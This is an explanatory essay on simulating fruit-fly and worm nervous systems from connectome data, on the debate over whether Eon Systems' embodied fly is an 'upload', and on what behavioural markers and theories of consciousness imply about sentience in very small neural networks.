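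Both the fly brain and the behaviors tested may help explain why Shiu's model did so well with no training and identical cells. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, points out that fly brains are very alike from one animal to the next and that wiring determines more of their function than it does in the mammalian cortex, where learning matters more. Feeding and grooming also involve fairly short routes from sense organ to motor output, so errors probably build up less than they would in a brain-wide loop. The model's success on these reflexes is therefore only weak evidence that it would work for hunger, sleep or memory.

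### Eon's fly gets a body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to groom and then eating. According to *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (Eon Systems, 2026), the company connected Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints.

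The program runs in a loop. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar or dust collecting on the antennae, activates the corresponding sensory neurons. The brain model calculates how the other neurons respond over the next 15 ms. The program then converts the activity of a few of the brain's output neurons into commands for the body. Finally, the body moves for 15 ms, which changes what the fly senses. Each spike takes 1.8 ms to reach the next neuron, so a signal can cross at most eight connections in each 15 ms step. Eon acknowledges that updating every 15 ms may be too slow for some behaviours.

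Most of the outputs are descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord. DNa01 and DNa02 steer, oDN1 sets forward speed, and aDN1 triggers grooming. Feeding is triggered by MN9, a motor neuron. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which act in groups. Eon's staff set by hand how much a given firing rate should turn the simulated fly or speed it up.

Controllers in the body, not the brain model, compute how to move the legs. Their builders had already trained them to imitate the walking of real flies. In a living fly, the nerve cord does much of this, but the FlyWire connectome doesn't include it.

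Eon also feeds activity from Lappalainen's visual model into the brain model, but the company calls this activity somewhat "decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does. A looming object activated escape neurons in the brain model, but the body had no escape behaviour yet.

### Was it an upload?

In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Eon's chief executive, Andregg (2026), called the result "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". He acknowledged that it couldn't form long-term memories and that nobody had scanned the fly's body. Two days later, Eon Systems published a longer list of limits. The simulation largely lacks internal state, learning and hormonal changes, and its neurons are simplified. The company also warned against taking the demonstration as proof that wiring alone is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour.

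The longer list is accurate, and it contradicts the announcement. If the video shows an upload, a viewer should be able to attribute the fly's behaviour to its simulated brain. Preserving Hope argues that the video would look much the same if a short script replaced the connectome and made the body groom when dusty, feed when touching sugar and otherwise walk. The Carboncopies Foundation adds that a body with its own stabilisers can turn even badly timed commands into a convincing step.

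Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington made a similar point in *The digital sphinx* by connecting a model of the worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly body. They linked the two with an artificial network, which they trained using deep reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. The virtual fly walked, even though the worm has no legs.

The paper's reviewers found the example striking but incomplete, because Brunton's team hadn't tried a randomly wired network in place of the worm's. Worm circuits can produce rhythms, and walking needs a rhythm, so the worm model may have contributed something useful. The comparison with Eon's fly isn't exact either. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning to join the parts, but Eon's account describes connections set by hand and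 controllers trained by imitation.

Still, a walking body is poor evidence of a working brain model. When Shiu's team shuffled the connections in 2024, the feeding response disappeared. The obvious test is to shuffle the embodied fly's brain in the same way and see whether it still finds its food, but Eon's post reports no such test. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* noted at the time that the company had released the code for the brain model but not for its connection to the body, so outsiders couldn't easily run the test.

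Shiu largely conceded the point. He told The Transmitter that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Andregg has defended the word by saying uploading comes in levels. Preserving Hope replies that by this standard, Shiu's model was already a partial upload in 2024, before it had a body, and so is any other model that uses some of an animal's wiring.

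A better test of emulation would compare the simulated neurons with those of a living fly. The Carboncopies Foundation suggests checking whether the fly's internal compass, a ring of neurons that tracks which way the animal is facing, behaves as it does in a living fly. Shiu and colleagues note that a similar LIF model had already reproduced the ring's dynamics, which suggests the aim is realistic. Zanichelli and colleagues, including Shiu, want the field to adopt standard tests that also cover behaviour in a body and responses to controlled disturbances.

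### Adding the nerve cord

The male fly connectome that Berg and colleagues describe includes the nerve cord, so a modeller can follow signals from the brain to the motor neurons. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* (2026) reported that programmers had it running the video games Doom and Super Mario 64 soon after its release. Mineault found that most such projects with public code don't complete the route from sensation to movement. The builder of one project, which plays the rhythm game Beat Saber, said it had learned a single track and couldn't play others.

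The hobby project *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) simulates all 166,700 neurons as leaky integrate-and-fire units with Shiu's parameters, takes webcam images as input and reads out 815 motor neurons. On a consumer graphics card, it runs about 1.5 times as fast as a real fly's nervous system. But the program combines the output of the leg neurons into one speed for each side of a small walking machine, whose mechanical linkages produce the steps.

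### The parts that deal with harm, reward and need

Andregg wrote that nobody knows what the virtual fly experiences and that Eon wants to give it a rich environment. We can check which of the systems that handle harm, reward and need in a living fly also work in the model, but whether simple units could feel anything is a separate question.

The model reproduces the effect of bitter taste, in that strong bitter input stops it from responding even to strong sugar. This is a simple trade-off like those researchers look for in animals. But only two neurons respond to both sugar and bitter tastes, and the bitter signal acts on cells just before the motor neurons. The model therefore seems to resolve the conflict close to the muscles, without needing a central scale for comparing good and bad.

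A bitter taste is a sign of poison rather than injury, and none of the tests that Shiu and colleagues report involves an injury. Receptors for heat and damage on the legs and body connect first to the nerve cord, so most of this pathway is missing from a model built on FlyWire, which maps only the brain. The male connectome contains more of the pathway, but no one has shown that it works in a simulation just by mapping the wiring.

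In the simulations, 613 neurons responded to at least one of the four kinds of taste input, and 12 of them (about 2%) probably release dopamine. In a living fly, such neurons adjust the value that the mushroom body gives a smell. In the model, a dopamine neuron's spike briefly raises its targets' voltage but does not change the connections between neurons, so even after a smell had been paired with a bitter taste a hundred times, the model would respond to the smell exactly as before.

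The model similarly lacks hunger. Shiu and colleagues explain that hunger acts on a fly mainly by changing how its sugar-sensing neurons respond, so an experimenter can imitate a hungrier fly by making those neurons fire faster. But the model never becomes hungry by itself, and a meal doesn't make it full.

| System | Wiring in Shiu's model | What it does there |
|---|---|---|
| Bitter taste | Present | Suppresses feeding |
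| Damage sensors on the body | Mostly missing | Nothing tested |
| Escape from looming objects | Present | Activates escape neurons, but Eon's fly can't flee |
| Dopamine neurons | Present | Act as ordinary excitatory cells |
| Learning in the mushroom body | Present | None, because connections never change |
| Hunger and thirst | Partly present | None, unless the experimenter imitates them |

Shiu's model also has no activity when it receives no input. A living fly's brain stays active between stimuli, and that activity depends on whether the fly is hungry, sleepy or alarmed. Any lasting mood would presumably have to be part of this ongoing activity. The model responds briefly to whatever the experimenter switches on, but it has no lasting state for those responses to change.

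Learning in the fly's mushroom body would be fairly easy to add, because biologists know much more about it than about learning in the worm. They know which connections change, and that dopamine arriving together with a smell usually weakens them. A modeller could apply that rule to the existing wiring and check the result against real flies. Hunger and arousal would be harder to add, because they depend on peptides and hormones whose targets and strengths a connectome doesn't show.

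### Is the larva an easier target?

The larva's brain is much smaller than the adult's but has all the wiring for smell, learning and choice. Winding and colleagues mapped 3,016 neurons and about 548,000 synapses in it, and the adult brain has 46 times as many neurons. But programmers can already simulate the adult brain faster than real time on a home computer, so simulating the larva's instead would save little computing time. Any advantage would have to come from having fewer cells to measure.

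The larva's advantage over the adult is smaller than 46-fold. If matching neurons on the left and right sides of the larva's brain have the same properties, a modeller would need about 1,500 sets of measurements. Schlegel and colleagues (2024) sorted the adult brain's neurons into about 8,450 types. If neurons of one type can share their properties, the adult would need between five and six times as many sets as the larva. Both would take a huge amount of work, but the larva is much closer to what a few laboratories could manage.

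Like FlyWire, the larva's map covers the brain but not the nerve cord. The sensors in the body wall that respond to heat and wounds connect first in the nerve cord, which also contains the circuits for crawling. A larval model that could flinch from a burn would need the nerve cord as well as the brain.

Researchers have also done less to turn the larva's map into a working simulation. Winding and colleagues traced how signals could spread through it, step by step. Shiu and colleagues point out that such methods measure how many steps separate two neurons, and are unlikely to show which neurons contribute most to a circuit. For the adult, modellers already have a running network, a list of tested predictions and a known set of failures. The adult is currently easier for a team that has only a wiring diagram and published data, but the larva would be better for one that planned to measure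 the cells of a small brain thoroughly and include the nerve cord.

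## How few neurons can produce the behaviour that is taken as evidence of feeling?

A fly can't report how it feels, so biologists look for behavioural markers of a capacity to suffer, such as tending a wound or putting up with heat to reach sugar. The worm *C. elegans* also shows several such markers. Researchers have traced one of them to five kinds of neuron. Artificial networks of about that size, which a programmer could easily build, can count objects or keep track of a direction. So either very small networks may be sentient, or the markers are weaker evidence than they seem.

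### How worms and flies score

In a 2021 review for the British government, Jonathan Birch and colleagues drew up eight criteria for judging whether an animal is sentient. *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects' welfare?* (Crump, Gibbons and colleagues, 2023) sets them out in full and treats each one an animal meets as making it more likely that the animal feels pain. The last column of the table shows which criteria *C. elegans* meets according to *What if worms were sentient?* (Zalucki et al., 2023).

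| Criterion | What the animal must have or do | *C. elegans* |
|---|---|---|
| Nociceptors | Receptors that respond to damaging stimuli | Yes |
| Integrative brain regions | Regions that combine information from several senses | Yes |
| Integrated nociception | Pathways from the nociceptors to those regions | Not claimed |
| Analgesia | Drugs or the body's own chemicals change the response to harm | Yes |
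| Motivational trade-offs | Flexible weighing of harm against reward | Yes |
| Flexible self-protection | Tending or guarding the injured spot | Not claimed |
| Associative learning | Learning about harm that goes beyond simple conditioning | Yes |
| Analgesia preference | Seeking out painkillers when injured | Not claimed |

Adult flies do slightly better: *Can insects feel pain?* (Gibbons, Crump and colleagues, 2022) found that they meet six criteria, which counts as "strong evidence" of pain on this scale. Fly larvae meet three or four, or "substantial" evidence. The larvae's lower score may only mean that fewer people have studied them, since Gibbons and colleagues found no good evidence that any insect fails a criterion. Bees met four in 2022, and *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees* has since added a fifth.

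The worm's score of five was higher than the bees' score in 2022, though different people did the scoring. Birch's team was stricter about the worm and didn't accept its trade-offs, because one reflex seemed merely to inhibit another. But the worm's main nociceptor connects directly to neurons that combine several senses, so it arguably meets the third criterion as well.

Many biologists also count lasting, mood-like states as evidence of feeling, though these aren't on the list. *When Do We Start Caring About Insect Welfare?* describes an experiment in which Melissa Bateson and colleagues taught honeybees that one smell meant something good and another something bad. They shook half the bees for a minute, as a predator attacking the hive might, and then offered the bees ambiguous smells. The shaken bees were more likely to respond as if these were bad. In fruit flies, a drug that reduces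 anxiety in vertebrates also reduces a tendency to avoid light. Worms speed up and ignore food for a while after an electric shock, and the researchers who found this called it a form of emotion akin to fear.

Becerra, Calixto and Orio (2023), in *The Conscious Nematode*, used different criteria and reached a more mixed verdict on the worm. They found good evidence that it combines its senses and has true sleep states, but nobody knows whether it has selective attention or maps objects in its surroundings.

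### A trade-off in five kinds of neuron

Zalucki et al. examined the trade-off worms make between food and avoiding octanol, an alcohol whose smell repels them. A worm feeding on bacteria quickly backs a short distance away from dilute octanol, then moves forward again and resumes feeding. A hungry worm away from food takes longer to stop, then makes a long reversal, turns and searches in another direction.

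Biologists have worked out much of the circuit by killing, silencing or activating one kind of neuron at a time:

1. ASH detects the octanol. Worms without ASH ignore it, whether hungry or fed. When experimenters switch ASH on with light, worms retreat in the same way whether hungry or fed, so ASH can't produce the trade-off alone.
2. AWC responds to food smells. It is active when there is no food and quieter when there is, and its activity prolongs reversals.
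3. AIB receives signals from both ASH and AWC. When biologists killed it, hungry worms stopped as quickly as fed ones.
4. RIM passes signals between AIB and AVA, but also loosens the link between them. With RIM silenced, the response becomes more predictable, like a reflex.
5. AVA drives the motor neurons for backward movement. Worms without it don't reverse.

Chemicals adjust the circuit according to whether the worm has food. When the worm eats, the NSM neurons, a pair in its pharynx, release serotonin, which makes ASH more responsive. A worm without food behaves like a fed one if experimenters give it serotonin. When food is absent, other neurons release octopamine and tyramine, which counteract the serotonin.

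Zalucki et al. call the five kinds of neuron necessary and sufficient for the trade-off. But each name covers a left cell and a right cell, so the circuit has ten cells. It also depends on the two NSM cells, because fed worms behave like hungry ones when those cells can't release serotonin. That brings the total to 12, not counting motor neurons. No one has tested the response to octanol after disabling RIM or AVA alone, so Zalucki et al. infer their roles from other work on reversals. The results for AIB are also puzzling, because killing it made hungry worms act fed, yet reducing its activity made fed worms act hungry. Five is therefore an idealised number, but even a circuit of 20 or 30 cells would be tiny.

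Some of the worm's other trade-offs may need even fewer neurons. Experimenters have put a barrier of copper or concentrated fructose between worms and a smell that usually means food. Worms cross more often when the smell is stronger, the barrier is weaker or they haven't eaten for a few hours. *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?* (Brown and Birch, 2025) reports that some decisions of this type need only three neurons: two that sense the competing stimuli and one that combines their signals.

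The three-unit toy model trades touch against food in this way. To make the trade depend on hunger, a programmer could multiply the food unit's weight of −0.5 by a hunger level between 0 and 1. At a hunger level of 1, a touch of strength 1 gives a total of 0.3, so the model stays. At a hunger level of 0.2, the total is 0.7, so the model retreats.

### Does a simple circuit rule out feeling?

Zalucki et al. argue that if the trade-off shows that worms have experiences, the circuit that produces the trade-off should also produce the experiences. But the circuit has an ordinary layout, in which sensory cells feed layers of interneurons that drive output cells. The retina, the primary visual cortex and the mammalian spinal circuits that respond to muscle stretch have similar layouts.

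None of these seems to produce experience in humans. An isolated spinal cord isn't aware of anything. People see flashes of light when doctors bypass the retina by stimulating the optic nerve. They can also see flashes without the primary visual cortex if doctors stimulate a later part of the visual pathway. Zalucki et al. conclude that a circuit of this kind is unlikely to produce experience in the worm either, and that making trade-offs is not a criterion for experience.

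The comparison is rather coarse, because it matches the number of layers and the general direction of signals, but the retina doesn't weigh food against harm. Feedback connections also outnumber forward ones in the mammalian visual pathway, while the reverse is true in the worm. And part of a human brain might resemble all that a much simpler animal needs. Zalucki et al. reply that an isolated patch of visual cortex isn't enough for sight, because monkeys became blind when surgeons removed large areas of cortex outside the visual areas. That result is evidence about what a monkey needs, but it provides little evidence about what a worm needs.

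The first step is doubtful too. A limp is good evidence that a dog is in pain, even though the spinal neurons that produce the limp probably feel nothing. A trade-off could also be evidence of feeling somewhere else in the animal. But this defence is weaker once we know how the behaviour arises. If a dozen cells fully explain the worm's choice, the choice gives us no reason to think that anything else in the worm, including a feeling, contributed to it. This is the more persuasive part of the case against the marker, and it doesn't depend on any similarity to the retina.

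Brown and Birch accept much of this for the worm but still treat trade-offs as a marker of feeling in other animals. They describe seven mechanisms that could produce a trade-off, four of which involve feelings. In one of the four, an animal feels or imagines several good and bad things at once, and the strongest feeling determines what it does. In one of the three without feelings, unconscious drives suppress one another, as in the effect of hunger on worms. The worm appears to add up attractive and repellent signals without representing the food, its location or the state of the worm's own body.

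Bees seem to make more complex trade-offs. In one experiment, bumblebees chose between a hot feeder with sweeter sugar water and a cooler one with weaker sugar water. They chose before landing, so they must have relied on memory. A follow-up with only ten bees found similar choices even when the feeders were empty. Brown and Birch therefore give more weight to trade-offs that draw on memory, several senses and a representation of the surroundings. The trade-offs found so far in bees, hermit crabs and rats have some of these features, while those found in worms have none.

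The worm may be less simple than it seems. Gourgou and colleagues reported in 2021 that worms can learn the route to food in a T-shaped maze, using touch and a sense of their own posture, and can still follow it after the food cues are gone.

Pain may not even help with trade-offs. Strong pain captures attention and makes people worse at comparing their options. A system that always balances costs and benefits smoothly might therefore be doing so without pain.

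### Small networks for other tasks

Nobody treats counting as a sign of pain, but it shows that an ability that looks clever can need only a small network. Lars Chittka and Jeremy Niven made this point in *Are bigger brains better?* (2009), the source of the 12-neuron pattern sorter and the small networks for judging number that Animal Ethics mentions. According to *Counting insects*, one of these number networks had 530 units. It could reliably tell two items from three, but did only slightly better than chance at telling three from four.

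Vasas and Chittka (2018), in *Insect-Inspired Sequential Inspection Strategy Enables an Artificial Network of Four Neurons*, got the number down to four. Their model imitates a bee that flies over the items in a picture one by one. The first unit responds whenever the brightness below changes. It strongly excites a second unit, which stays near its maximum, and weakly excites a third, which rises a little with each item. A fourth unit subtracts the third from the second:

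evaluation = recent brightness changes − accumulated count

Suppose the first term stays at 1 and each item adds 0.06 to the count. The evaluation is then 0.82 after three items and 0.76 after four. If the simulated bee leaves whenever the evaluation falls below 0.8, it will accept a picture with two items and reject one with four. The model matched real bees on several tasks and did better than they did at telling an empty picture from one with two items.

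Four units can do this because the bee's flight turns a picture into a sequence of flashes. The four units don't include the circuits that steer the bee or those that detect light. Vasas and Chittka expect a real bee to need more neurons, perhaps tens, to cope with noisy signals.

Rapp, Nawrot and Stern (2020), in *Numerical Cognition Based on Precise Counting with a Single Spiking Neuron*, trained a single leaky integrate-and-fire neuron to fire once for each handwritten "1" in an image of mixed digits. Its count was exactly right for 48% of the images, compared with 41% for a convolutional network. But the neuron had 10,000 synapses, each with a trained weight, and a separate program imitating four layers of the visual system first converted the image into spikes.

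| Ability | Units | What the number leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Trading food against a repellent smell, in the worm | 10 cells of 5 kinds | Cells that release serotonin and other modulators, motor neurons |
| Counting items one by one | 4 | Early vision and control of the flight path |
| Counting digits in an image | 1 | Four-layer conversion of the image into spikes |
| Holding a heading, in theory | 4 | Signals that report turning |

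The last row comes from work on the fly's internal compass, a ring of neurons in which a patch of activity moves round as the fly turns and stays in place when the fly stops, even in the dark. Theorists had assumed that such a ring needed many neurons, because a small one would settle into a few fixed directions. Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, found from recordings of flies walking in darkness that the fly's small network holds its heading surprisingly smoothly. The core of the network has about 50 neurons, according to Nautilus' *The Power of Small Brain Networks* (2024), and in the team's models as few as four could do the same. Smaller networks needed more precisely tuned connections.

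Brown and Birch's proposal requires a trade-off to depend on an internal representation of the world. A heading that persists in the dark is a simple representation of the animal's orientation in its surroundings. If four neurons can hold such a heading, requiring a representation won't by itself exclude tiny networks. But a heading is only one variable. An animal that remembers where it was hurt and weighs that against its current hunger needs much more, and none of these studies gives the minimum number of neurons for doing both.

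### What small circuits do to the evidence

Someone could accept that any network with the right behaviour may be sentient, however small. That would include the three-unit toy model, and also a route planner that weighs road tolls against driving time. Hardly anyone will want to go that far, so most people have to accept that a trade-off alone is weak evidence. Bayes' rule shows how weak:

odds of sentience afterwards = odds before × P(marker if sentient) / P(marker if not sentient)

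Suppose 90% of sentient species make trade-offs and 30% of non-sentient ones do too. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 3, so seeing an animal make trade-offs raises its chance of being sentient from 1% to about 3%. The discovery that a very small circuit can produce trade-offs is a reason to raise the 30% figure, because if evolution can easily produce the behaviour without feeling, more non-sentient species will have it.

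The usual reply is that several markers together are stronger evidence than one. Five independent markers that each triple the odds of feeling would multiply them by 243, raising the same animal's probability of feeling from 1% to 71%. But if all five come from one simple mechanism, they count as one piece of evidence, and the probability rises only to about 3%.

In the worm, the markers seem to overlap. ASH is a nociceptor, AIB combines its signal with the smell of food, serotonin changes how ASH responds, and together they produce the trade-off. The same dozen cells therefore do much of what is needed to meet four of the worm's five criteria. An animal that met four criteria through separate systems would be a much better candidate. Nobody yet knows how independent the markers are in other animals. Brown and Birch note that researchers haven't established whether species that make trade-offs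 also tend to pass other tests, such as learning to connect two events separated in time.

Shared ancestry gives the markers some further support. Weir points out that a rat's grimace is better evidence of pain than an AI avatar's, because the rat's brain has regions known to play a role in human pain. A fly's brain is much less like ours, but no one designed a fly to look as if it were in pain. Its behaviour evolved because it was useful, and if feelings are one way evolution produces such behaviour, the fly may have them.

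### Judging a simulation

Neither reply helps much with a simulation built to show the marker. The programmer will make it trade harm against reward whether or not it feels anything, so both probabilities in the fraction are close to 1 and the odds don't change. More markers won't help if the programmer put those in deliberately too. Five of them would multiply the odds by 1 five times, which leaves a 1% chance of feeling at 1%.

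This has already happened with some markers. The review *Do insects feel pain?* observes that robots show more human "pain-like" behaviour than insects do. Holding a conversation used to be a classic sign of consciousness, and language models can now do it. According to the paper summarised in Faunalytics' *What If We Assumed That All Animals Are Conscious?*, this means we need to look for other markers as well. That is sensible advice for studying animals, but a programmer can add any missing markers to a simulation.

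A simulation copied from an animal is different, because some of its behaviour may come from the copied wiring. Shiu and colleagues tuned their fly model only on sugar, so the way bitter tastes suppress its feeding is evidence that it contains part of the fly's mechanism. This is evidence of feeling only if that mechanism involves feeling in the fly. The conflict between sweet and bitter seems to be settled close to the motor neurons, so the mechanism may be no more than the competition between signals found in the worm.

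The living fly's score of six doesn't apply to the model, with or without Eon's virtual body, because the model lacks most of the sensors for damage and can't learn.

A better test would leave some markers out of the building process. A team could build a fly simulation using wiring data and recordings from healthy flies, then damage one of its simulated legs. If the simulation began to guard that leg and learned to avoid the place where the damage happened, without being trained to do either, it would most likely have reproduced the fly's own way of dealing with injury. For anyone who accepts that software can feel, any evidence that flies feel pain would then apply to the simulation too. A simulation of only the worm's octanol circuit couldn't produce this kind of evidence, because it has no other systems in which an unexpected marker could appear.

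## Do theories of consciousness set a minimum number of neurons?

Most theories of consciousness require a kind of processing, such as feedback between brain areas, but don't set a minimum number of neurons. Critics have worked out that the smallest network that would qualify as conscious under several of these theories has fewer than ten neurons. The best-known explicit minimum is 100,000 neurons, which was proposed tentatively in 2020.

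### Networks of two to nine neurons

In *Consciousness & the small network argument*, Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) took several leading theories of consciousness literally. For each one, they looked for the smallest network with the property that the theory associates with consciousness. If that network is plainly not conscious, the property can't be enough for consciousness.

The neuroscientist Victor Lamme ties consciousness to recurrent processing, in which later stages in the brain send signals back to earlier ones. Two neurons connected in both directions are enough to form a loop of this kind. Other theorists emphasise synchronous firing, which three interconnected neurons can produce. Still others treat perception as a closed loop between sensing and acting. A thermostat also has such a loop, and two neurons could do its job, one sensing the temperature and the other switching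 the heater.

Stephen Grossberg's theory requires a slightly larger network. He proposed that conscious states are resonant, meaning that neurons compete, the winner suppresses its rivals, and feedback between the winner and its inputs keeps the activity going for a few hundred milliseconds. Three competing neurons and three input neurons can do this, perhaps with a seventh to control how closely the input must match what the network has learned. These seven neurons can learn and hold a working memory.

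The largest example has nine neurons. In 1998 Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman proposed a measure of complexity that is high when a group of neurons interacts strongly within itself, only weakly with the rest of the network, and has many possible states. Herzog and colleagues imagined three clusters of three neurons with weak links between the clusters. Each neuron's state consists of *p* bits, so it has 2^*p* possible states. The neurons in a cluster settle the first bit by majority vote in 100 ms, the second in 50 ms, the third in 25 ms, and so on:

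100 + 50 + 25 + … + 200/2^*p* < 200 ms

If *p* is 10, each neuron has 1,024 states and the neurons in the cluster come to match on all ten bits in 199.8 ms. Since *p* can be arbitrarily large, nine neurons can reach a high level of complexity.

No real neuron works like this. With ten bits, the last vote takes 0.2 ms, but a spike lasts about 1 ms. If each vote took at least 1 ms, the neurons would have to stop at seven bits, or 128 states. The example uses few neurons by making each one very powerful. In a footnote, Herzog and colleagues mention that three neurons described by one equation each can produce steady states, rhythms and chaos, as can a single neuron described by three equations. Any minimum number of neurons therefore depends on how much each neuron can do, just as the number of units needed to imitate a rat neuron depended on the type of unit.

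The argument also relies on intuition. Herzog and colleagues expect readers to find it unbelievable that two neurons in a loop have experience, and most do, but they offer no evidence that the neurons have none.

Even if the intuition is right, these properties may still be necessary for consciousness. Herzog and colleagues accept that feedback probably is. A neuron's voltage fades within tens of milliseconds, but people seem to become conscious of a stimulus only after several hundred, so something has to keep the signal going. The seven-neuron network is no objection to Grossberg's claim either, because he claimed only that all conscious states are resonant, not that all resonant states are conscious.

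### Why a large number isn't enough

A theorist could avoid these examples by adding that the network must be large. Herzog and colleagues reply by imagining a line of neurons, each connected only to its left and right neighbours. Three neurons in such a line don't seem conscious, and there is no obvious reason why ten billion would be. Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020) add in *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness* that a network of millions of neurons behaves like a single neuron if they all do the same thing.

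These examples show that no number of neurons is sufficient by itself, but a minimum number could still be necessary. A novel, for example, needs tens of thousands of words, even though having that many words doesn't make a text a novel. Consciousness might likewise need a kind of organisation that can't fit into fewer than a certain number of neurons.

Other requirements that a theory might add need hardly any extra neurons. Herzog and colleagues argue that attention could be a single extra input from a second small group of cells. Requiring cognition doesn't exclude simple systems either, because a pocket calculator, which is presumably not conscious, calculates the square root of 2 better than most people do.

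John Taylor, whose own model was among those criticised, responded in a commentary the same year. According to *The Small Network Argument* (2009), a blog post that quotes him, he called it disturbing that so many models became suspect because they could work with a network "of the order of 10–100 or so" neurons. The worm, with 302, is just above that range. But Taylor was describing how small a network has to be to cast doubt on a theory, so the range gives no reason to think 302 neurons are enough for consciousness. Doerig and colleagues also cite Taylor for the claim that full consciousness occurs only in networks with many neurons, but they don't say how many.

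### How theorists have replied

Some theorists accept that tiny networks are conscious. Lamme has allowed that they may have a trace of consciousness. Integrated information theory (IIT), which Tononi proposed in 2004, has the same implication. It identifies consciousness with a quantity called Φ, which measures how much a system's parts do together beyond what they do separately. Φ is above zero in any network with feedback, so two neurons in a loop are slightly conscious. It is zero in a network that passes signals only forwards, even one with ten billion neurons. (For a computer, IIT applies the test to the physical circuits and ignores the program.)

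If very small networks can be conscious, it is harder to explain why a larger brain has only one subject. Herzog and colleagues imagine two separate networks of three neurons, each with its own consciousness, and ask what happens when someone connects them. They might merge, stay separate, or form several new groups. A fly's brain contains a huge number of small loops, so a theorist who grants consciousness to each loop has to explain why the fly is one subject rather than thousands. IIT's rule is that only the part of the system with the highest Φ counts. Doerig and colleagues object that Φ is partly arbitrary, because other measures satisfy the same basic assumptions and give very different results.

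Two neurons may be IIT's minimum for consciousness, but they wouldn't necessarily have welfare even if they were conscious, because nothing in a bare loop between them makes one state good and another bad.

Other theorists add requirements that tiny networks can't meet. On higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious when the system also represents itself as being in that state. Doerig and colleagues argue that if any second stage of processing that represents the first is enough, a very simple program qualifies as conscious. They add that if the second stage has to be a thought in the ordinary sense, we can't tell from the theory which nonhuman animals have one.

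Michel and Lau, in *Higher-order theories do just fine*, answer with a version of higher-order theory called perceptual reality monitoring, which a few connected nodes can't implement. The monitoring mechanism has to distinguish activity caused by the outside world from activity the brain generates itself, and meaningful signals from noise. It then has to pass its results to a general system for forming beliefs and making rational decisions.

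Michel and Lau give no neuron count. The last requirement would probably account for most of the neurons, because a system that can reason about anything presumably needs far more than one that only chooses between two smells. The reply convincingly excludes the tiny networks, but it doesn't determine whether a fly's decision-making is general enough.

Global workspace theory faces the same objection. On this theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, so that many specialised processes can use it. Doerig and colleagues think that two outer neurons connected to a small recurrent core would fit this description. Naccache (2020), who helped to develop the theory, replied that global workspace theory can solve the problem. Doerig and colleagues think that attention schema theory may escape the argument, because it requires a brain to build a model of its own attention,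 which is plausibly a complex task. Michel and Lau wonder whether a fairly simple artificial network could build such a model.

A third reply, from *Hard criteria for theories of consciousness?*, a post on the blog SelfAwarePatterns, is that global workspace and higher-order theories are meant to supplement what neuroscientists already know about brains. They aim to explain why brain-like systems are conscious, so nobody should apply them to seven neurons in isolation. Doerig and colleagues themselves give an example of how such a misreading could arise. When each eye sees a different picture, people are conscious of only one at a time, and the two alternate every few seconds. A six-neuron model explains the alternation, but that doesn't make it a model of consciousness.

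This is a reasonable defence of the theories, but it makes them of little use for worms and flies. If a theory only explains the difference between conscious and unconscious processing in a brain already known to be conscious, we can't use it to determine whether an unfamiliar brain is conscious. It is even less useful for a simulation, because we are trying to find out whether the simulation is like a brain in the relevant ways.

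### The figure of 100,000

Feinberg and Mallatt argue in *Phenomenal Consciousness and Emergence* (2020) that consciousness emerged in three stages. Life came first, then nervous systems that support reflexes and simple brains, and finally brains with a set of "special neurobiological features". One of these features is a brain with many neurons, which they tentatively put at more than 100,000 (">100,000?").

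The list also includes many types of neuron, image-forming eyes and other elaborate sense organs, and several levels of processing with extensive two-way communication between them. The brain must also have selective attention, memory, maps of the body and surroundings, and neurons that code stimuli as good or bad. Feinberg and Mallatt propose the whole set as sufficient, so 100,000 neurons would not be enough on their own. The number is one rough indication of the complexity they have in mind.

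Feinberg and Mallatt made the list by first deciding which animals are conscious. They assumed that an animal has conscious images if maps from several senses converge in its brain, and that it has good and bad feelings if it can learn new actions from their consequences in complex ways. They concluded that only vertebrates, arthropods, and cephalopods such as octopuses meet both conditions, and then listed the other neural features these animals share. The figure of 100,000 neurons therefore describes animals they had already classified as conscious, rather than a threshold found by experiment.

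The figure of 100,000 neurons doesn't describe all arthropods. In 2012 Alexey Polilov reported that adults of the tiny wasp *Megaphragma mymaripenne* have about 7,400 neurons, yet they fly, see with compound eyes and find the insect eggs in which they lay their own. Either these wasps are an exception or the figure is too high.

A fruit fly larva's brain has 3,016 neurons by Winding and colleagues' count, and the adult's has 139,255. If 100,000 were the cut-off, a fly would become eligible for consciousness during metamorphosis, when its brain acquires most of its adult neurons. That is possible, since the larva also lacks image-forming eyes and its behaviour is simpler. But more than half of the adult's neurons are in the optic lobes, which process vision, so without them the adult brain would also fall below the cut-off. It would be odd if a fly could no longer feel pain because it had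 lost its optic lobes.

Feinberg's *Neurobiological emergentism* (2025) again includes the number in a list of features, now as "approximately > 100,000" without the question mark. Feinberg gives no new evidence for dropping the question mark. He classifies *C. elegans*, sea slugs and amphioxus as "presentient", between sensing and feeling. Amphioxus is a small fish-shaped relative of the vertebrates that may have more than 20,000 neurons. He classifies all arthropods as sentient, so the larva counts as sentient because it is an insect, even though its brain has far fewer neurons than amphioxus may have.

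Feinberg judges complexity by the number of neurons, how specialised they are, how many levels of processing they form and how much the levels interact. He gives no formula for combining these, so we can't tell whether a brain of 50,000 highly specialised neurons would rank above one of 200,000 similar ones. But he predicts that measures such as Φ will rise in sudden steps between his stages. If researchers found a step near 100,000 neurons, that figure would have much better support. The fly evidence he cites is inconclusive. One comparison of electrical activity across species found signs of "possible awareness" in fruit flies, but the researchers said more work was needed.

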